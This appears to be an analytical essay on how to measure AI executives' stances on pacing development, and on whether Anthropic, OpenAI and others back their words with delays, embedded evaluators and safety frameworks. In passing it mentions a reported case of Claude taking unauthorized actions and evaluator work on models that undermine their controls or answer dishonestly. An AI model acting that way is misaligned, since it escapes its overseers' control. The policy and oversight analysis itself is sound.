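The first two sentences share 12 of their 13 words, and the cosine similarity of their word counts is 16 ÷ 17, or 0.94. Yet a company that followed the first would slow only when both conditions were met, while a company that followed the second would slow when either was, so they would act differently in two of the four possible scenarios. The third sentence means much the same as the first, but they have no words in common, so their similarity is 0. Many analysts also delete common words before counting. The standard lists of these words include "and", "or", "if" and "will", and deleting them makes the first two sentences identical.

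Embeddings largely solve the problem with the third sentence, because a network learns that "rivals" and "competitors" mean nearly the same thing. They are much less reliable at distinguishing the first two sentences, which have the same subject and almost the same wording.

In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), Carvão, Adler and colleagues used embeddings to score 91 laws and other policy documents on 31 policy measures. They divided the documents into 1,854 overlapping chunks of about 200 words, compared each chunk with descriptions of the measures, and based each document's score for a measure on its best-matching chunk. The 20 documents they had chosen as models of safety policy averaged slightly higher for national security (54.7 out of 100) than for safety (53.3). They interpret this as a real overlap, since cybersecurity belongs to both subjects. They may be right,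 but two documents with quite different proposals could also get similar scores.

They also warn that their scores measure whether a topic is present, not whether a provision promotes something, restricts it or grants an exemption. A law that imposed a waiting period on frontier models and a law that exempted them from one could get nearly the same scores.

### Topic, sentiment, stance and policy content

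Suppose an executive writes, "Sadly, we may have to stop training for six months." The *topic* is AI training. The *sentiment*, or emotional tone, is negative. The *stance*, or whether the speaker is for or against something, is mildly in favour of a pause. The *policy content* is a six-month halt to training, with no trigger and no requirement that anyone else act. If a colleague writes, "Happily, nobody needs to stop training," the topic is the same but the sentiment and stance are opposite. Someone who writes, "Stop training until outside auditors approve the safeguards," shares the first executive's topic and general stance but wants a different policy.

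Topic is the easiest of the four to measure automatically. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted key terms in documents OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. On OpenAI's website, "safe" and "safety" reached 687 mentions in their peak year, while "ethics" and related words never exceeded seven in a year. Only 16 of 424 web articles used any of the ethics words. The article that used them most was about appointing a compliance officer, and used "ethics" only in the title of his previous job at Uber.

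The counts are good evidence of which words OpenAI prefers, but they can't show what it would do about safety. Even the frequent word "safety" needs interpreting. *What is Safety?* (Zou, Lima and De, 2026) analysed how leading AI companies use the word in public documents, and concluded that the companies' language strengthens their legitimacy and makes it seem normal for safety to be experimental.

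In stance detection, people or software label texts as for or against a proposal. This comes closer to what a study of pacing needs, but it requires a clearly stated proposal, and "pacing" is not one when speakers disagree about what it means.

### Two studies of the same essays

Two researchers have compared AI executives' writing, and both included two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) read the two essays closely and found the same rhetorical structure in both. Each man distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions, presents advanced AI as the next step in human history, acknowledges risks without changing his argument, and implies that companies like his are indispensable. Although the two men's companies have different philosophies of risk, Barkett concluded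 that the structure comes at least partly from the position the companies share.

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, put the same two essays in different groups. He coded 14 texts by seven executives and investors, sentence by sentence, for excessive trust in technology as a solution to social problems. Each text's score was the weighted number of codes expressing such trust minus the number opposing it, per 1,000 words. He found a broad spectrum of views. Altman's essay was among the texts that most strongly expressed this trust. He gave Amodei's as an example of "benign techno-optimism", which combines high hopes for technology with openness to solutions outside it.

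These findings are compatible, because Barkett compared how Altman and Amodei argue, while Pérez-Urbina compared what they believe about technology. A headline writer could still cite one as proof that they agree and the other as proof that they don't. Neither study is about pacing, and each relies on one researcher's reading, which no second coder checked. Pérez-Urbina also included only texts of at least 750 words and left out most spoken ones, so Hassabis and Musk are missing. These criteria would also exclude all of Altman's and Musk's first replies to Amodei.

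Others have collected statements without coding them. *AI labs' statements on governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gathers quotations from three labs up to August 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) sets out what companies and their leaders have said about extreme risks, including Altman's warning to Congress that requiring government approval for AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. These collections are useful for finding texts, but their compilers chose which quotations to include. The forum post's compiler says that its quotations tend to focus on safety.

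### Language models as coders

A language model can read every statement a leader has made and fill in the seven points within minutes. Models do this kind of work well on some tasks. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of how academics use language models, describes an "ask-and-average" method in which researchers ask models to place political texts on an ideological scale and average the answers. The results match expert surveys and measures based on how politicians vote. But models may do less well at coding positions on pacing, because the scheme is new and their training text contains far more about left and right.

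The largest test of what can go wrong is *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues. They used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, producing 13 million labels. They then used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos are further to the right on economics than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from the original labels. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some attempts to classify ideology or framing, which are closer to what a study of pacing would have to do.

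Today's models are considerably more capable than those in the study. Baumann and colleagues found that better models make fewer errors of this kind, but that even very accurate ones can still make them. Small error rates add up in comparisons between people. Comparing two leaders on seven points takes 14 answers. If a model codes each answer correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all 14 are right is 0.9¹⁴, or about 23%.

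The wording of the prompt can also affect the result. Baumann and colleagues could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect by trying different models and a few paraphrases of the prompt, but the choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk that they could account for. This is because no style of prompt is much better on average, but a researcher who tries many can choose the one that gives the desired answer. Someone who wanted to show that AI leaders agree could probably find a prompt that produced that result.

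A speaker's identity can also bias how a model codes a statement. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, used language models to repeat an experiment in which people judged whether political statements were positive, negative or neutral, sometimes knowing which party had made them. Knowing the party biased people's judgments only when the party was extreme, but party labels biased the models' judgments for centre-left and centre-right parties too. A model trained on thousands of articles about Amodei's caution may similarly code an ambiguous sentence as cautious because it is attributed to him. There is also a conflict of interest, since the obvious models to use are Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and they would be coding statements by people who run or helped to build the companies that make them.

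*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and what companies disclose about them, takes several sensible precautions. Its researchers gave Claude models written codebooks and required a supporting quotation for every label. A second model recoded samples, and the researchers compared the first model with a human coder on 100 incidents and 100 passages from company filings. They resolved disagreements themselves and released the codebooks and prompts. However, all the models came from Anthropic and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than their agreement with the human.

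### What a single label leaves out

Journalists often summarize reactions by giving each person one label. One press tally sorted 21 reactions to Amodei's essay into supporting, mixed and opposed. On a scale like that, Altman and Musk would both naturally count as supporting, though Altman has given at least an implied answer to all seven questions and Musk to only one. "Mixed" could cover both Hassabis, who liked the direction but not yet the details, and Karpf, who shared Amodei's worry about a race but didn't want the industry to police itself. "Opposed" could cover both someone who wanted an immediate halt and someone who wanted no limits.

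The label "supporting" would leave out important details in Huamani's article. Days before Amodei's essay came out, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and said it would continue to support state laws that strengthen "the broader AI safety ecosystem". That statement is relevant to whether Altman wanted to override state laws when he later called for "consistent" federal requirements, but he would be labeled "supporting" either way.

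More colourful labels have the same weakness. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) summed up Amodei's July proposals as "Gate the danger" and the employees' statement that month as "Build the brake", though Amodei had signed that statement. It described Altman as trying to be on both sides of the divide. Seventeen days earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had described Altman, Amodei and Hassabis as converging on "remarkably similar prescriptions". The later article covered more people, so the two don't directly contradict each other. But neither lists questions that would let a reader check how similar the prescriptions were.

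### How to design a sound study

The researchers should write a sampling rule before they read the statements. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of company filings, is a good model. It explains how each group of companies was selected, and reports that 444 of the original 495 sentences about AI remained after headings and vague mentions were removed. A study of pacing has so few speakers that it could include everything the head of each frontier developer said between two fixed dates about the speed of AI development. It should include interviews and short posts, because otherwise the sample will leave out Musk again.

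The codebook should define each of the seven questions and list the permitted answers, including "unstated". Without that option, coders will guess. Pérez-Urbina notes that 18 of the 19 executives and investors he identified didn't sign the 2023 pause letter, and treats this as a sign that they rejected the safety-first thinking of the time. Some of them surely did, but a missing signature is weak evidence. Coders should also copy out the words that support each answer, so that others can challenge it.

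Researchers should remove the names of people, companies and products before coding the statements. This won't always work, since anyone who follows AI would recognize "Dario is right" even with the name blanked out. When a language model does the coding, researchers can test whether the speaker's identity affects the result by attributing the same sentence to Amodei in one run and Musk in another. If the code changes, the model is using information about the speaker.

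At least two people should code every text independently, and the study should report kappa for each question, because an average could hide a question that nobody can answer reliably. With so few leaders, two people could do this in a few days. Language models would be more useful for searching long interviews for relevant passages, or as an extra coder alongside the humans, in the spirit of *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026). Researchers who use models as coders should choose the models and prompts in advance and report every combination they tried, as Baumann and colleagues recommend.

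Finally, the researchers should publish the texts and their codes, including those the coders disagreed on. If one coder thinks Altman's "consistent" refers to companies and another thinks it refers to states, the word is ambiguous, and a majority vote won't resolve the ambiguity.

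## Do the developers' actions match their words?

Classifying every statement correctly would show what each leader has said, but not whether the leader meant it. To judge sincerity, economists and political scientists look at what a person gives up or risks by making a statement or taking an action.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. A listener can still learn something from it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that the listener can learn more when the two sides' interests match more closely.

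Suppose a company knows how dangerous its models are, on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator, who thinks every value equally likely, wants restrictions as strong as the danger, and the company wants them 0.1 weaker. The regulator can't trust a precise figure, because if it did, the company would report 0.1 less than the truth. The most it can learn is whether the danger is above or below 0.7. It then sets restrictions at the midpoint of that range, either 0.35 or 0.85. At a danger of 0.7, the company would like restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it has no reason to lie about which range the danger is in. If the company wanted restrictions weaker by 0.25 or more, the regulator would learn nothing. A vague phrase such as "we need to pace the frontier" may therefore be as much as anyone could believe from a speaker with a lot at stake.

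A listener can learn more from actions than from words. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes a hypothetical market in which employers can't see which applicants are productive. A productive worker is worth 2 to them and anyone else is worth 1. A year of education costs a productive worker 0.5 in effort and money, and costs the others 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of education and 1 to everybody else, the productive workers spend 0.75 to gain 1. The others would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so they don't bother. Employers can then identify the productive workers by their education even if it teaches them nothing, but only because it costs the two groups different amounts.

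In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a government can make a threat credible. It can sink costs, by spending money it won't get back whatever happens, such as on moving an army to the border. Or it can tie its hands, by making sure it will suffer later if it backs down, such as by making a public threat when voters would punish a retreat. A delayed training run is mostly a sunk cost, because the company can't recover the weeks. A public promise to admit evaluators ties a company's hands, because people can catch it breaking its word.

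### How far should a reader's opinion move?

Call a company sincere if it would accept slower research to reduce the risks of AI even at some cost to itself. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain company is sincere. She estimates that 95% of sincere companies would endorse a popular call for pacing, and that 80% of insincere ones would too. After an endorsement, the probability that the company is sincere is

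(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 ÷ 0.875, or about 54%.

The company then delays an important training run without waiting for its rivals. The reader thinks 40% of sincere companies would do this and 10% of insincere ones. Her estimate that the company is sincere rises from 54% to about 83%.

The second step assumes that the delay would be unattractive to an insincere company. If the delay brought good publicity and did the business little harm, perhaps 30% of insincere companies would do it, and her estimate would rise only to 61%. All these percentages are invented, but they show the question to ask about each item in the record: how likely would a company be to do the same thing if it didn't care about pace?

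### What Anthropic has held back

Anthropic slowed some of its work before Amodei published his September essay. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before resuming its old work. Fortune (2026) reported that these moves began in April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. But these steps are weak evidence of what Anthropic thinks about the pace of AI, because any company has strong reasons to fix its security after an incident.

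The measures that Amodei announced on 30 November are better evidence, because he said that no incident had prompted the main one.

| Measure | What it holds back | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of at least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Other research and development |
| 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model in research on more capable ones | Research with older models, and safety work with the new one |
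| Staff moves | The teams that make models more capable | The work of those who remain |
| Hold on general release | Sales of new frontier models | Some use inside the company |

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, stresses that the delay affects an unreleased generation, not the models customers use now. Amodei wants to use the time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

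Some reporters merged this delay with the hold on releases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) opens with Amodei "pausing the release" of the company's latest model, and describes the six weeks as part of that pause. But the training delay applies to a model that doesn't exist yet, while the hold on releases applies to models Anthropic has already trained. The hold has no end date and lasts until the company improves its misuse classifiers, the software that detects attempts to use a model for harm. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

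The staff moves may slow research most directly. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved indefinitely to alignment, security and monitoring. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now leaving the teams that build models. A company that only wanted to look careful could have hired more safety staff without taking people from those teams.

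Anthropic can't recover what it has already given up by taking these steps, but it has hardly committed itself to continuing them. According to Parekh, Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop the 14-day wait next year without breaking a promise.

Outsiders also can't easily confirm the delay. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public announcement, an employee would probably expose a fake delay. That is a reason to believe Anthropic has postponed the run, but it doesn't show that the postponement hurt the company much. Investors didn't seem to think it did, since Nolan reports that the shares rose roughly 7%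 when the market opened. Other news may have affected the price, but if investors don't penalize a delay, an insincere company could delay a run too.

### Is six weeks a long time?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland says is probably a slight underestimate. The group uses a computer model of how researchers, computing power and AI's help with research improve AI, and how better AI then speeds up research. Many of the quantities are uncertain, so the group runs the model with a wide range of values. Half the simulated delays are shorter than the median and half are longer.

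A six-week delay sets a company back only a few days because its research continues in the meantime. Suppose its researchers find a better training method every week. If the next run starts six weeks late, it can use six more weeks of improvements, so the finished model will be better than if the run had started in November. The company mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers during those weeks.

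In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) use "overhang" to mean progress that a company has discovered but not yet used. They say overhangs are a problem for the limits OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed, because a company that kept improving its methods could catch up very quickly once a limit ended. They still think such limits would help, since an overhang is harmful overall only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained. Anthropic's delay also creates a small overhang.

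Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial". He argues that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese models rarely trail them by more than six to twelve months. If Anthropic leads by three months, six weeks is half its lead.

Amodei compares the delay with the distance between competitors, while Lifland asks when anyone will have dangerous AI. A company could give up half its lead and barely change that date, because its rivals would carry on. The delay would then be good evidence of the company's sincerity but would do little to slow AI. Lifland's reasoning also counts against Amodei's comparison. If Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods, the company may fall less than six weeks behind in what it knows how to build, even if its next product is released six weeks late.

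The 14-day wait may matter more, despite looking smaller, because it would apply to each new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the same forecasting model, Gould and Bostock estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

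For comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15% cap on the share of computing power companies use for capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast self-improvement, by about a year. The company in the paper's illustration starts at 64%, so it would have to cut capability research by more than three quarters. None of the voluntary measures on Amodei's list comes close to a cut of that size.

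### What the evaluators found at Anthropic

Anthropic acted quickly on its promise to embed evaluators. On 18 September, six days after the essay, it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

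METR, whose staff had seen a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, published two reports on 5 November. The public version of the risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain, with a central estimate just below two and an admission that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

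This is some evidence that the arrangement works, because an insincere company would have preferred evaluators who didn't question its figures. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about double speed. This doesn't contradict Amodei's essay, since a company can work at double speed and still be slower than it could be, but the essay doesn't imply that Anthropic's research had become slow.

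Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe how its conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That concern is sensible for anyone who wants to slow the industry, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would give the same reason.

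### OpenAI's promise and its pilot

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would "do the same" as Anthropic on employee-like access for evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo Research will have a team of six spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

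OpenAI set conditions for the assessors that employees don't usually work under. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions limit its conclusions.

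OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. This may all be true, but Altman had promised a level of access, not a pilot. Tomek Korbak, one of three employees with safety roles whom OpenAI fired in the autumn, called the September post "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so he knew what useful access involves, though he may bear a grudge over being fired. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, a weaker commitment than Altman's pledge, which OpenAI didn't mention.

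Altman's promise tied his hands in Fearon's sense. It was specific enough for reporters to compare with the programme, and OpenAI has had to defend the differences between the two.

OpenAI has also accepted delays that an endorsement doesn't require. It paused some training for two weeks in August and, according to Altman, paused some again in September. Fortune reported that OpenAI has a new monitoring system that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour by a model, and pauses the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. These steps followed accidents, so they are weaker evidence about pace than a delay that didn't follow an accident would be.

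In November Pachocki published OpenAI's internal measurements of perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. He acknowledged that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting a real disadvantage. OpenAI can't undo the disclosure. But according to Larsen and colleagues, the graph of these measurements also shows remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. OpenAI has become more open about its speed, but it hasn't shown that it has slowed down.

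### Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI

There is much less to judge at the other two companies, Google and Musk's. Neither is known to have delayed a training run for the sake of pacing since September, or to have given outsiders the access that METR has at Anthropic. Both signed the White House accord, but its auditors won't check how fast companies develop AI. Musk's company has been expanding its business, and launched a network of commercial partners in October.

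Hassabis and Musk haven't broken any promises about pace, because they didn't make any. So OpenAI, which partly kept a promise, has had worse press on this subject than companies that promised nothing. A leader who notices this may decide to stay vague, so critics who want more specific promises should give some credit for partly keeping them.

### What the companies would do if rivals don't hold back

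Frontier developers publish safety frameworks describing the tests and safeguards they will use as their models become more capable. The clauses about rivals are the closest they have to an official position on who else must act. Several companies have made these clauses more conditional.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Early versions allowed exceptions when rivals were acting recklessly, but pausing was the rule. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy, arguing that the risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so a company that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much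 safer. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development as needed while it had a significant lead, until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk. This commitment would lapse if Anthropic lost its lead.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. The framework xAI published in August 2025 sets numerical limits for deploying a model, such as a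 maximum rate of dishonest answers on a particular test, but gives little idea of how the company would respond to its rivals.

These clauses would work differently in practice. If a careless company well behind the frontier released a dangerous model, OpenAI could consider relaxing its requirements, but Anthropic would still have its lead and so should keep delaying. If a careful company caught up with Anthropic and kept strong safeguards, Anthropic's duty to delay would lapse, while OpenAI would have no new reason to relax its requirements.

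In February Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, and in September it called for an industry-wide slowdown. The belief that no company can do much alone explains both moves, though they look inconsistent. That belief fits less well with Anthropic's decision in November to hold back a training run without any assurance from its rivals. But by Karpf's account Anthropic was in the lead, so the delay is what one would expect under its policy. Its commitment will face a harder test if OpenAI or Google overtakes it.

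### How companies kept an earlier set of pledges

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the Biden White House, including outside testing and protection of model weights. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani (2025) scored the companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by turning the commitments into detailed criteria and checking what each company had publicly disclosed about meeting them.

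The average score was just over half. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Musk's company, xAI, had not signed, so the study did not cover it.

A score of zero may mean that a company did nothing, or that it acted without disclosing it. Companies have a legitimate reason not to describe their security in full, since the details would help thieves. Still, a pledge that outsiders can't check does little to constrain a company. The study's scores also may not predict later behavior, because OpenAI scored high but has since fallen short on embedded evaluators.

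Voluntary commitments can be useful even when companies don't treat them as binding, because legislators find it easier to require a practice that several large developers already follow, or have at least said in public matters. Amodei relies on this when he presents Anthropic's experiments as first steps towards the law he wants.

### Whose interest would a slowdown serve?

Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. He argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, that the company will revise them if they get in its way, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went public on 19 November. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the share sale raised a record $81 billion. Amodei announced the training delay eleven days after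 the company went public, when it already had the money.

Karpf suspects what is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In the standard version, established firms ask for licences that small competitors can't afford, then keep growing. One reply is that a slowdown doesn't fit this pattern, because limiting the leaders gives everyone behind them time to catch up. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would restrict Anthropic.

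This reply answers the simple version of the charge. It is weaker against the claim that Anthropic wants to make its existing practices compulsory, because rivals would have to spend more to introduce evaluators and risk reports than Anthropic spends to continue using them. A slowdown that applied equally to every frontier company could also preserve the current ranking, which would benefit the leading company.

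A cartel is perhaps a better comparison. Companies in a race may all spend more on computing power than they would like because none dares to spend less than the others. An agreement to slow down could save each of them a great deal of money and let them sell each model for longer. A company could then support the agreement out of greed, fear of catastrophe, or both, so we can't infer from its support which motive is stronger.

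Anthropic's delay and its hold on releases are better evidence of sincerity than its support for a law, because a would-be cartel member gains nothing by holding back alone while its rivals go on as before. Even so, the company had other reasons to want good publicity that month. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that days earlier a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei maintains that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. That seems fair, and it means that readers have to judge each act separately.

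### Why a sincere company may do nothing

In the earlier example, a company's unilateral delay raised the reader's estimate of the probability that it was sincere. If she started at 50% and the company did nothing, her estimate would fall only to 40%, because she expected 60% of sincere companies to do nothing too. If she expected only 15% of sincere companies to act, because of legal obstacles and competition, her estimate would fall only to about 49%.

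American antitrust law is one obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal whether or not it does any good. Safety is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that forbade its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court held that the act doesn't allow a defence based on the idea that competition is itself unreasonable. Four AI companies that agreed to train smaller models would face a similar problem, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

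The law restricts agreements much more than it restricts companies acting alone. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to postpone its own run, and any of its rivals could lawfully do the same. Competition may be what stops them. In their July statement, which now has 1,386 signatories, employees of the frontier companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. For a sincere firm in an assurance game, an agreement can therefore be the only way to slow down without losing ground to rivals, even though it is also the step most likely to be illegal.

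Agreeing on what to do is also hard. The industry has discussed three pacing proposals, and The Information suggests that getting every frontier developer to agree will be even harder than pacing the technology. A company that wants a common limit may reasonably wait to set its own until it knows which measure the others will use.

These excuses don't apply to every measure. A company can admit outside evaluators, let them read internal messages or publish how it divides its computing power without making an agreement with a rival or delaying any model's training. Outsiders may leak secrets, but Anthropic has given METR employee-like access and remains at the frontier, so a company that refuses can't easily blame competition. Failing to admit evaluators is therefore stronger evidence of insincerity than failing to delay training.
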